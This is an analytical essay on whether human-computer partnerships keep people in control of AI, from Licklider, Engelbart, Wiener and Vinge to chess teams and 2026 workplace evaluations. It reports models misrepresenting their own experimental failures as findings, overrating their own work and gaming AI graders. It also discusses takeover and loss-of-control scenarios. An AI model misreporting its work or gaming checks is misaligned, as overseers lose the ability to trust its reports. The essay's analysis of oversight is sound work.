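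The physicist Stephen Hawking took a similar idea to a much larger audience in 2001. He told Highfield (2001) that computers might develop intelligence and take over. He said people urgently needed direct connections between computers and the brain, so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. The Independent, reporting on another interview that year, described the aim as keeping computers "tools under human control". Hawking also favoured genetic engineering, but conceded that it would take about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers doubled their speed every 18 months. At that rate, computers would become 4,096 times as fast in the time it took a genetically altered child to grow up.

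Hans Moravec, in *The Senses Have no Future* (1997), expected biological humans either to adopt the mechanisms of robots, and so become robots themselves, or to "retire into obscurity". He was describing how people could keep up with the machines, which would not necessarily give them control.

### People set the goals

Licklider and Engelbart both support the idea that people set the goals. Licklider also had people set the criteria and evaluate the results. Engelbart described a system that develops a person's understanding and solves problems, and wrote that both processes are subject to human "motivation, purpose, and will".

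Neither Licklider nor Engelbart offered much argument that amplified humans would stay in charge. Engelbart's version of the claim is nearly true by definition, because the human is the only part of his system that has purposes. It does not cover an artifact that pursues its own aims, which is what people fear from AI.

Even in Engelbart's fictional demonstration, the computer helps shape the person's plans. The augmented user, Joe, works with a program that monitors how he uses the computer, occasionally interrupts him with questions, and evaluates how well his methods are working. Joe spends about five minutes of every hour on this review, which almost always changes the slant of his approach for the next hour and often changes his short-range plans.

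One could reply that a good colleague or a diary has the same effect without being in charge, and that Joe still decides whether to change his plans. Engelbart also wanted the system to let people change their minds at almost any point. This is a good answer for Joe, who belongs to the group that designs the system, but it is less reassuring for someone who had no say in what the review measures. A person who tries to do better on that review every hour for ten years may adopt the designers' idea of good work.

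It also matters which people set the goals. Licklider pointed out that any system people make is meant to help somebody, but that the person it helps may be outside the system. A radar operator in an air defence network serves goals that commanders chose. Vinge saw a similar problem in his proposal for software that would give groups their own rules of order. He intended it for project teams, and warned that in politics such automation "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

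The premise is true of the systems Licklider and Engelbart had in mind. The two men showed that people can design computers to serve the user's goals, but a designer can also choose not to.

### The machines do more of the work

The older tradition offers much less support for the claim that people will keep setting the goals, and Licklider comes close to denying it. He expected people to supply the goals "at least in the early years" and thought the partnership between people and computers would probably end. Engelbart set no such time limit, but he did not argue that people would stay in charge no matter how much work the machines took over.

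Licklider had also seen how people could lose the leading role without anyone deciding it. In humanly extended machines such as SAGE, people do only what the designers could not automate, and those who remain "are there more to help than to be helped".

Each step towards such a system can be sensible. Suppose a firm's buyers use a program that lists prices, and then choose the suppliers themselves. Later the program also recommends a supplier, and the buyers nearly always agree. The firm therefore lets the program place the orders, and asks the buyers to deal only with suppliers whose paperwork the program cannot read. Nobody has changed the firm's goals, but the program now chooses most of the suppliers and the buyers' job is to assist it.

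The best reply is that people can have authority over work they don't do. The firm's owner may never have bought anything for it but can still close the purchasing department. Similarly, in Ashby's table game, a controller who only names the target gains control as the regulator improves. In the example, control has moved from the buyers to the managers, who are outside the system in Licklider's sense but are still human. So people could do one per cent of the work, or none, and remain in charge, as long as someone can state the goals, tell whether the system is meeting them, and stop it.

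Competition makes it harder to keep these conditions in place. If a machine takes one second to make a decision and a person takes a minute to approve it, a firm that keeps the approval needs 61 seconds for each decision, while a rival that drops it needs one. Vinge thought that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of every advance in automation were so compelling that outlawing an advance would merely ensure that someone else got it first. He also thought that building rules into a superhuman machine that were strict enough to make it safe would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model.

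Vinge's argument is too sweeping. Hospitals ask for second opinions and companies pay auditors, even though both slow work down, because mistakes also do harm. A check can survive competition if the organisation that pays for it also benefits from it soon enough. The checks most at risk are those that protect outsiders or prevent the kind of rare disaster that Licklider left to human operators.

### The computer in the executive seat

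A person must be able to judge a machine's work to decide whether to accept it. One scene in Engelbart's report is an unusually good test of this, because in it he let the computer take the lead.

Joe has written a description of a new category he wants to establish, and now he needs a short name for it and a definition precise enough for the computer to use. He starts a process and tells it which description to work on. A statement appears on the screen, then another, with two adjectives below it and a graduated line between them. Joe looks through his notes, thinks for a moment, and marks a point on the line with a light pen. The technique comes partly from the semantic differential, which psychologists introduced in 1957 to measure what a concept means to a particular person.

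Each question depends on Joe's earlier answers. "It is actually the computer that is now in the executive seat", he explains. He called for the process, but he does not have to remember its rules or forms of analysis. After a little over a minute the screen shows two possible names, a chain of associations to help him remember the new one, a list of the existing categories closest in meaning, and a definition in a special language.

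Joe clearly sets the goal. He decided that he wanted a category, chose the description and started the process.

Joe has much less power over the criteria. The people who built the process decided that a good name should be easy to remember and suit the kind of concept it stands for, and a psychologist on the staff had developed the memory techniques. Joe's answers describe what the concept means to him, but they don't change what counts as a good name or definition.

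Joe can also reject the result. He can study the definition, take it apart, check its references, and see whether he and the computer can improve it. But he adds that his colleagues have worked on the process so much that its definitions are "hard to improve". A busy person who hears this will probably stop checking, and being able to reject a result is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to do it.

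So Joe has the first power in full, little of the second, and a power of rejection that he may rarely use. That is enough control for naming a category, where a mistake does little harm and he will notice it when the name proves awkward. The same arrangement would be more worrying if the process were choosing a missile's target.

Other details in the demonstration make independent judgement harder. Joe's group has come to rely on the computer, which they call the Clerk, to check new statements for inconsistency and point out their weaknesses. If Joe asks the Clerk to check the definition, the same system both produces and examines the answer.

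In another passage, Joe compares the computer to an inventor's assistant. The assistant carries out a complex procedure, stops at any step that is too hard, gives the inventor just enough information to do that step, then carries on. Engelbart wrote that neither of them had to understand the overall nature of the routine. At that step, the inventor is in much the same position as the buyers who deal with difficult paperwork, except that the inventor asked for the routine and will see whether the finished device works.

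That difference suggests the best reply, that people can often judge a result without understanding the process that produced it. Minsky (1984), in an afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, observed that people drive cars without knowing how the engines work. Arithmetic is a clearer example. Most people need some time to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,633, but if a machine gives them 89 and 97, they can check the answer with one multiplication.

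Minsky's next example, that people ride in cars without knowing how the driver works, is less reassuring. A passenger can tell whether the car has arrived, but may not know whether the driver took a needlessly dangerous route. Many of the problems Engelbart cared about are similarly hard to check. A diplomat who receives a draft treaty has no quick check like multiplying 89 by 97, and the treaty's faults may take years to appear.

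A system can also produce more results than people can judge. Suppose it produces 5,000 a day, five of them seriously wrong, and a person has time to check 50 chosen at random. That person will find a serious error about once every 20 days, during which the system will have made about 100. Software could pick out suspicious cases, which might help a great deal, but then the person would be relying on the software to pick the right ones.

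### Wiener's warning about fast machines

Two months after Licklider's paper appeared, the mathematician Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines can outpace their users. He rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. People might in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, he wrote, but only long after it had finished. He gave the example of a car that may hit a wall before its driver can react to what they see and stop.

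Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that reviewed its earlier games and adjusted how much weight it gave to pieces, mobility and other features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines had escaped "the completely effective control" of their makers. The example shows that a program can surprise its programmer, but it doesn't show that the programmer could no longer switch it off.

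Wiener replied that an off switch is not enough, because people may have a working switch and not know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but falls over because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory programmed for maximum production could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

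The bottle factory also has the wrong goal, since its owner wanted profit but specified bottles. Wiener feared the same mistake in war. The military could not train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to use war games. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

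He expected that for a long time the brain would do better than any machine at some level of thinking, although that level might keep rising. But he doubted that a servant could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He imagined a clever Greek slave who controlled the actions of a less intelligent Roman master. The master gives the orders, but the slave influences the master's beliefs so much that the orders may matter little.

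Augmentation partly answers Wiener. He returned to the subject in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019) about handing a decision to a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance". Licklider wanted to free people from that requirement. In an interactive system, a person can state a rough goal, look at the first results and correct the goal, as Joe does each time he marks the line with his pen. The owner of the bottle factory would have noticed the growing stock of bottles if the system had prompted for permission to continue every morning.

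But this answer depends on the machine waiting for the person. Wiener saw the difference in speed as one of the chief dangers, and competition gives people a reason to stop making the machine wait. Interaction can therefore protect a designer or scientist with an afternoon to spare much better than it can protect a general with four minutes.

### Whether others would welcome the amplified person's control

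People could keep all three powers and still be the wrong people to hold them. Licklider and Engelbart had little reason to discuss this, because their users were scientists, lawyers and officials with the abilities they were born with, and others already had some experience of restraining such people.

Engelbart did imagine how augmented people would treat one another. In the demonstration, several people work on the same material from separate stations. Anyone can attach an objection at the point of disagreement and mark it as something the group must eventually resolve. "No one can dominate the show", Joe says, because people seldom have to listen to one another while they work. But everyone on this team has the same equipment and wants the project to succeed. Joe also estimates that three people working this way are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without the equipment.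 He says this to recommend the system, but a competitor without it might feel threatened by that advantage.

One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that intelligence amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution had led people to regard competition "in a deadly light", and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He was sure only that people should consider his proposals and that they might provide more options.

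Vinge also doubted that amplified people would stay the same people. In the best future he could imagine, humans would become their own successors and treat unaltered people kindly, perhaps even giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Unaltered people would seem to be in charge but would have none of the three powers. The successors' human origins would not guarantee their sympathy either. A mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with the soul it had originally been.

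An amplified elite would be a problem even if amplification left everyone's character unchanged, since ordinary people with a large enough advantage can do great harm, whether that advantage comes from tools or implants. The objection about evolved aggression concerns character, and it is a weaker reason to prefer AI. A machine without human aggression may still have a harmful goal, like Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner by maximizing production.

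Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued over this comparison in 1999. Den Otter reasoned that uploading seemed at least as good as AI whether uploaded people kept the main parts of their personalities or changed beyond recognition. In the first case, the kind ones would protect the rest of humanity, and the others would probably compromise rather than risk a lethal conflict. In the second, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI.

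In *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, Yudkowsky replied that complete change was much more likely. In that case, he argued, the human route would have no advantage over AI, and it had so many preconditions that a nuclear war or a nanotechnology disaster might come first. He saw zero chance of uploading millions of people together and keeping them level with one another. He also thought human minds were messy and not built to survive redesign, so changing them carried a far higher risk of "destructive insanity". He wrote that even from a selfish standpoint, he would rather trust an AI than himself.

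The point about redesign is still serious, because someone who alters a mind may damage the judgement needed to notice the damage. But Yudkowsky's preference for AI also rested on his belief that altruism was "the default state of intelligence". He gave even odds that a superintelligence would be benevolent and called 10 per cent an extremely pessimistic estimate. He later abandoned his belief in default altruism, and without it there is much less reason to choose the AI. TsviBT reports that Yudkowsky has since come to see human intelligence amplification as a main way to escape the danger from AI, provided that people can first delay AI.

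Vinge was more hopeful in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* than he had been in 1993. He distinguished a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and would probably be impossible to plan for. IA might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up as the runaway approached and give them some control over events. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that people will stay in charge.

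Vinge still accepted the objection about aggression, which he now credited to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis had joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge suggested two ways to reduce the danger. Since nobody could ban secret military research on IA, people should strongly encourage public research. As many people as possible should also benefit, because humanity as a whole was already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

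TsviBT answers the worry about an elite in a similar way. If only a few people have access to a powerful technology, a minority with bad intentions might capture it, or its users might begin to behave worse. If it is widely available, the majority becomes better at restraining those who misuse it. The argument depends on wide availability, but access could not be wide at first. With genetic methods, the first amplified children would have grown up before most other families had their turn. Wide access also gives more power to people who want to do harm, so it works only if restraining them becomes easier at least as fast as doing harm does.

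People who hope to become superhuman also disagree about what they would do with the power. Den Otter thought that a superintelligence would seek total control. In *Re: IA vs. AI*, a message of August 1999, den Otter quotes Max More's reply that total control was not desirable even if More himself had it, and that uploads would simply be more people to have productive exchanges with. Den Otter answered that above a certain level of personal power, the drawbacks of competition outweigh its benefits. Other people might welcome an amplified More but would have good reason to worry about an amplified den Otter, so the premise can't be true of amplified people in general.

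### Whether amplification would keep people away from AI

Even if all four premises were true, amplification would not be safer than AI if it led people to build AI sooner. The argument treats the two as alternatives, but Vinge pointed out that work on AI often has applications in IA, and vice versa. Yudkowsky told den Otter that, on the available evidence, people who worked on IA tended to turn to AI. That evidence may have been mainly his own move to AI after writing a guide to enhancing human intelligence.

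TsviBT accepts that many amplified people might go to work on AI, but gives several reasons to expect less danger overall. If clever people were already curing diseases and producing abundance, people would have less motive to gamble on AI. Cleverer researchers would also see the danger more easily and find it harder to explain away. Building an AI that does good is harder than building one that does harm, so extra ideas should help careful builders more than careless ones. These predictions are reasonable, but researchers who understand the danger can still continue because they expect a rival to build the machine if they don't.

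TsviBT also applies the reversal test, which Bostrom helped to develop. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. TsviBT acknowledges that this is not a proof. Someone who fears that AI will arrive before people understand it could reject the first premise, because a less intelligent world might take much longer to build AI.

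## How long humans add something to the partnership

The hope that amplified people will stay in charge assumes that somebody still wants them in the partnership. Licklider thought the interim, in which people still add something to the partnership, might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years. One way to tell whether it has ended is to compare how well the person alone, the machine alone, and the pair do the same task. During the interim, the pair does best. Once the machine alone does as well as the pair, an employer who pays for both has a reason to keep only the machine, whatever its designers intended.

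Competition can remove the person even sooner, because a person has to add more than they cost. Suppose a machine produces £1,000 worth of analysis a day alone and £1,030 worth with an analyst. If the analyst earns £200 a day, the firm is £170 better off without them. The same 3 per cent improvement would easily cover the analyst's pay if the work were worth £1 million a day. People should therefore stay in the partnership longest where small improvements are very valuable.

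People could keep the authority to set goals and reject results even after they had stopped improving those results. A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon is a much better judge of whether it would work, because the patient's authority doesn't depend on medical skill. But if people kept this authority over the machine, somebody would have to be willing to accept worse results than it could achieve alone.

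### Chess teams from 1998 to the present

Chess is a good first test because Vinge proposed human-computer chess teams in 1993 and players soon tried them. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In 1998 he promoted "Advanced Chess", in which both players use a computer during the game, and that June he played six games of it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*.

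The match ended level, with two wins each and two draws, The Independent reported. Shortly before, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at quickplay without computers, as Hartston (1998) reported in *Chess* in May. The computers may have caught tactical mistakes Topalov would otherwise have made, and so removed much of Kasparov's advantage. But ten games are too few to be sure, and the two matches had different formats. Kasparov then won a five-minute playoff. Polhill (1998) wrote in *Chess* that neither man had time to plug his laptop in, and thought the playoff was the only decent chess of an "utterly futile exercise".

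In June 1999 Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the second León match, according to The Independent. Anand used chess programs expertly and Karpov had little experience with them, so training with the programs probably mattered, as Engelbart would have expected. Anand was also in better form, so it is hard to judge how much the training mattered.

Neither match included a computer playing alone, so neither could show whether a grandmaster and a program together played better than the program by itself. People noticed this at the time. ChessBase's *Topalov eliminates Karjakin in León*, written after five years of such events, repeats the joke that the computers "had the assistance of a top Grandmaster".

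An online freestyle tournament in 2005 came closer to a proper test, because it let people, computers and any mixture of them compete. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later wrote that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He credited the amateurs' victory to how they directed their programs to examine positions in depth.

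That is good evidence that people still added something in 2005. The winners contributed largely method, one of Engelbart's four means of augmentation, and it made up for a great deal of missing chess knowledge. But engineers can also put method into software. A program can compare the evaluations of several other programs, or spend longer on the positions where those evaluations differ.

Human-computer chess teams kept their advantage over engines for a while. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event such teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42, though the totals mean little without the number of entrants of each kind. Engines then improved greatly. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat the leading program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

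The rating system used in chess gives a rough idea of how far people have fallen behind. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Lists of computer ratings put the best engines at least 600 points above the highest rating any person has reached. With a gap of 600, the person would score about three points in a hundred games. The figure is approximate because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

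A person much weaker than an engine might still have something to add, such as knowledge of a few positions that engines misjudge. Correspondence chess is the best place to look for this, because players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use engines. In recent world championship finals, nearly every game has ended in a draw. Perhaps the players no longer improve on their engines, or perhaps good play on both sides leads to a draw even when they do. In either case, the kind of human contribution that won a tournament in 2005 had become hard to detect within about 15 years. Correspondence players still have complete authority over each move, even when they choose the one the engine recommended.

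### What 106 experiments found

Researchers have run the three-way comparison on many tasks besides chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI pair with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

On average, the pairs did worse than whichever party, human or AI, was better alone. The effect size was −0.23, measured as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the better party scored 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the pair would score about 67.7. The pairs still did clearly better than people alone, by 0.64, so AI was helping the people.

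The average conceals a large difference between tasks:

| Comparison with the better party alone | Effect size |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, such as classifying images | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing text | +0.19 |
| The person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is uncertain, since only about a tenth of the effects came from such tasks and the result is compatible with no gain. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because choosing the better party after seeing the scores tends to favour whichever was lucky.

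Two of the experiments show why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. In one, people classified photographs of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In the other, the task was to detect fake reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The designer Josh Clark (2024) uses this second experiment as a warning about supervision in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

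A pair in which the person can overrule the machine improves on the machine by

share of cases overruled × (person's accuracy in those cases − machine's accuracy in those cases)

Suppose people overrule the machine in a tenth of cases. If they are right in 40 per cent of those cases and the machine was right in 60 per cent, the pair's accuracy is two percentage points lower than the machine's alone. A person who is worse overall can therefore help only by knowing which cases the machine gets wrong. The bird-watchers apparently could identify those cases, while the people judging reviews could not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

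In more than 95 per cent of the systems they examined, the person made the final decision. The fake-review experiment is therefore an example of a person having authority without contributing anything, and that authority lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

These numbers are out of date, because the experiments ended a few months after the release of GPT-4 and most tested systems much weaker than those of 2026. The finding that adding AI helps when the human is the stronger party, but not when the AI is, may last longer. If it still holds, each task at which AI overtakes people moves from the row with a gain of 0.46 to the row with a loss of 0.54. However, the experiments did not randomly assign which party was stronger, so the studies in the two rows may also differ in other ways.

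### Diagnoses by vote and research by machine

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models gave for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than groups of doctors or groups of models, because people and models made different kinds of mistakes.

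A made-up vote shows how a weaker member can help. Two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A third voter joins them and the majority decides. If the third is a copy of the first model, the two copies always win and the group stays at 90 per cent. If the third is a doctor who is right only 70 per cent of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the models', the group reaches 93.6 per cent:

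0.9 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.936

A third model with 90 per cent accuracy and equally unrelated mistakes would bring the group's accuracy to 97.2 per cent. The doctor is valuable only as long as developers can't build another accurate model that fails in different ways.

The researchers combined separate answers, so the doctors contributed to the diagnosis but could not overrule the group, the reverse of what happened with the fake reviews. The gain might not persist in a hospital where one doctor sees the models' answers and then decides.

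In one AI safety study, human ideas added nothing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each researcher tried to reduce one fault in another model, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and used the model's scores on safety benchmarks to improve the method.

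For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best automated methods beat theirs. Giving the automated researchers human ideas as a starting point did not improve the results. This second test comes close to comparing the machine alone with a human and machine working together, although the people contributed only at the beginning.

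The task suited machines because a benchmark score, rather than a person's judgment, determined whether a method worked. An automated researcher could keep trying methods until the score rose, much as Ashby's solver would have run until it met its condition. People added nothing to the search, but they had supplied the criterion by choosing the faults and writing the benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

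Most professional work has no such benchmark, and there the results favour people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In an October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

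A person still had to recognise when a result came from a flaw in the experiment, as one failure shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November results met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

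A model can average 82 per cent and still fail every task, because one bad fault can spoil a whole report. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 14 per cent of the time (0.82¹⁰). At 98 per cent per requirement, it will meet all ten about 82 per cent of the time. A person can therefore be needed on nearly every job and, soon afterwards, on only a few.

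Epoch has already seen this happen on a small scale. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The test compared machines with an employee standard and did not measure how people and machines perform together. Reviewers who can find and fix a model's mistakes clearly add to its work, but the pairing is worthwhile only if checking and fixing take less time than doing the task from scratch. The Remote Labor Index, a broader measure, also does not test pairs. It tests whether AI can complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose about sixfold, from 2.5 per cent at the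 index's release to 15.8 per cent with Claude Fable 5. People were still better on most projects.

### Whether evaluation lasts longest

Licklider left evaluation to people and set no date for that to end. Epoch found that models overrate their own output, and Owen and Bye subtitled their report on automating AI research "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch's finding supports Licklider's choice, because a model that cannot recognise better work cannot safely replace the person who selects it.

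Using a second model as the judge may not help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, but the danger is real, because a judge that has the same mistaken standards as the first model will approve its mistakes.

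The 2024 meta-analysis suggests the opposite of Licklider's arrangement, in which humans did the evaluating. Human-AI pairs lost most on decisions and did best at creating content. In chess, too, evaluation was among the first tasks players handed to computers. Commentators now check the engine's score to see whether a grandmaster's move was good.

In mathematics, machines can take over only part of evaluation. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a formal version of its AI's proof in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The written version is 1,147 pages long. The formal version is in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so nobody has to read all the steps to know that they follow. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what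 mathematicians intended, because the software would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Machines can test whether a result meets a criterion once people have made the criterion exact. Deciding on the criterion is harder to hand over, and much of Epoch's work depends on standards its staff have never fully written down. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still designed a cluttered graphic, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. But people can't count on unwritten standards to protect their role, because a model may learn those standards from examples even if nobody has managed to state them as rules.

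People may also find evaluation harder before machines get better at it. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. Mollick (2026) similarly finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

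Reviewing a model's draft saves less time when the faults are harder to find. Suppose a report takes a person eight hours to write. If the model's draft has obvious faults, a reviewer might find them in one hour. If the faults are hidden in conflicts between sources, finding them might take six. The reviewer still adds something, but an employer in a hurry will be tempted to skip the review, especially if most drafts are sound.

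One kind of evaluation does not depend on skill in this way. When a family chooses a house, its own preferences help determine which choice is right. A program might learn to predict those preferences very accurately, perhaps better than the family could before seeing the rooms. Even if the family could not improve the prediction, it would still have good reason to make the decision itself.
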